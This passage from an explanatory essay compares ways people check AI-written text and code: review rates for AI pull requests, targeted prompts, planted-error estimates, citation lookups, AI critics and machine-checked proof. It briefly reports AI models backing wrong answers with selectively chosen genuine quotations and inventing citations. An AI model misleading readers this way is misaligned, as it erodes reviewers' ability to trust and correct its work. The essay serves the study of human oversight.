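Evidence on how often people review AI-generated code is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large set from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests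 that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those that did was lower by a median of only eight percentage points. This gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who had contributed the code. But the review rate dropped below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", and human review generally declined as signs of automation increased.

### What each remedy asks of the reader

The remedies differ mainly in how far they still depend on someone noticing that a sentence is wrong:

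| Remedy | What the reader has to do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed instructions | Look for a named kind of error | Errors that nobody thought to name |
| Planted test errors | Read as usual, then see the score | Real errors unlike the planted ones |
| Source-by-source checking | Look up every claim | Omissions, and errors in the sources |
| AI critics | Judge the critic's objections | Errors that the critic also misses |
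| Machine-checked proof | Check that the formal statement means what it should | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

Instructions seem to help most when they direct attention to the specific conflict. Everyone noticed the problem with burying survivors when the question pointed to it, and reminding people which sea Moses parted helped them reject Moses without causing more false alarms. More general prompts help less. A Cochrane review of ten studies of training for peer reviewers found that emails reminding them to use reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods and results. Training might slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A doctor is therefore more likely to benefit from being asked "Does this reply conflict with the patient's current medicines?" than from being told "Please review carefully."

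Planting errors makes them less rare and shows readers what they have missed. This may help readers improve, although Shaw and Nave tested feedback only in combination with payment. Planted errors also allow an organisation to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose someone adds ten errors to a report, and a reader finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If the planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the report originally contained about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real errors, so about six are left. This estimate is rough, because finding seven out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, so between one and 26 real errors could be left. Pooling results from many documents would narrow the range. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the document goes to a patient or a court.

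Comparing two readers instead of planting errors can underestimate the total, because the method assumes that the readers' misses are unrelated. If each finds 13 errors and nine are the same, the estimated total is 13 × 13 / 9, or about 19. If both find the same 13 errors in a report that contains 20, the estimate is 13 × 13 / 13 = 13, and the organisation would conclude that nothing was left when seven errors remained.

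The obvious defence against invented citations is to look up each source. This doesn't rely on the reader noticing an error, and it works even if the reader knows little about the subject. But at two minutes each, checking 40 citations takes 80 minutes, which may use up much of the time the AI saved. The reader also has to check the text around each quotation, because Wen and colleagues' models sometimes supported a wrong answer with a genuine quotation taken selectively from the passage. Even then, checking the claims in a text won't reveal what it leaves out. To find omissions in a draft, a doctor would have to start from the patient's record and look for what is missing.

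AI critics can read everything without getting tired, and they can tell people where to look. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described going to the line of code that an AI comment pointed to and reaching a conclusion independently, which keeps the human judgement separate from the AI's. But this may not make the workload manageable. The study's results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code, though its survey evidence is only correlational.

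The arithmetic for a second human reader also applies to an AI critic. In LeGris and colleagues' puzzles, models' success rates were closer to each other's than to people's, so a critic may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. It is worth testing the critic on known errors from that model. When the critic flags no errors, people may also take that as proof that there are none, since they already tend to adopt an AI's answer instead of admitting that they don't know.

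Machine-checked proof requires the least attention from readers. A person or an AI writes the argument in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The check does not depend on how persuasive the argument sounds or how tired the reader is. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

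A person still has to confirm that the formal definitions and the final theorem mean what mathematicians intended, but that is far less to read than 15,000 pages. The method can also verify that a program meets a precise specification. It can't verify a reply to a patient or most of a legal brief, because nobody can state in a formal language everything that would make them correct. Some of the checking can still be automated, and even a simple program can look up every case a brief cites and flag those that don't exist.
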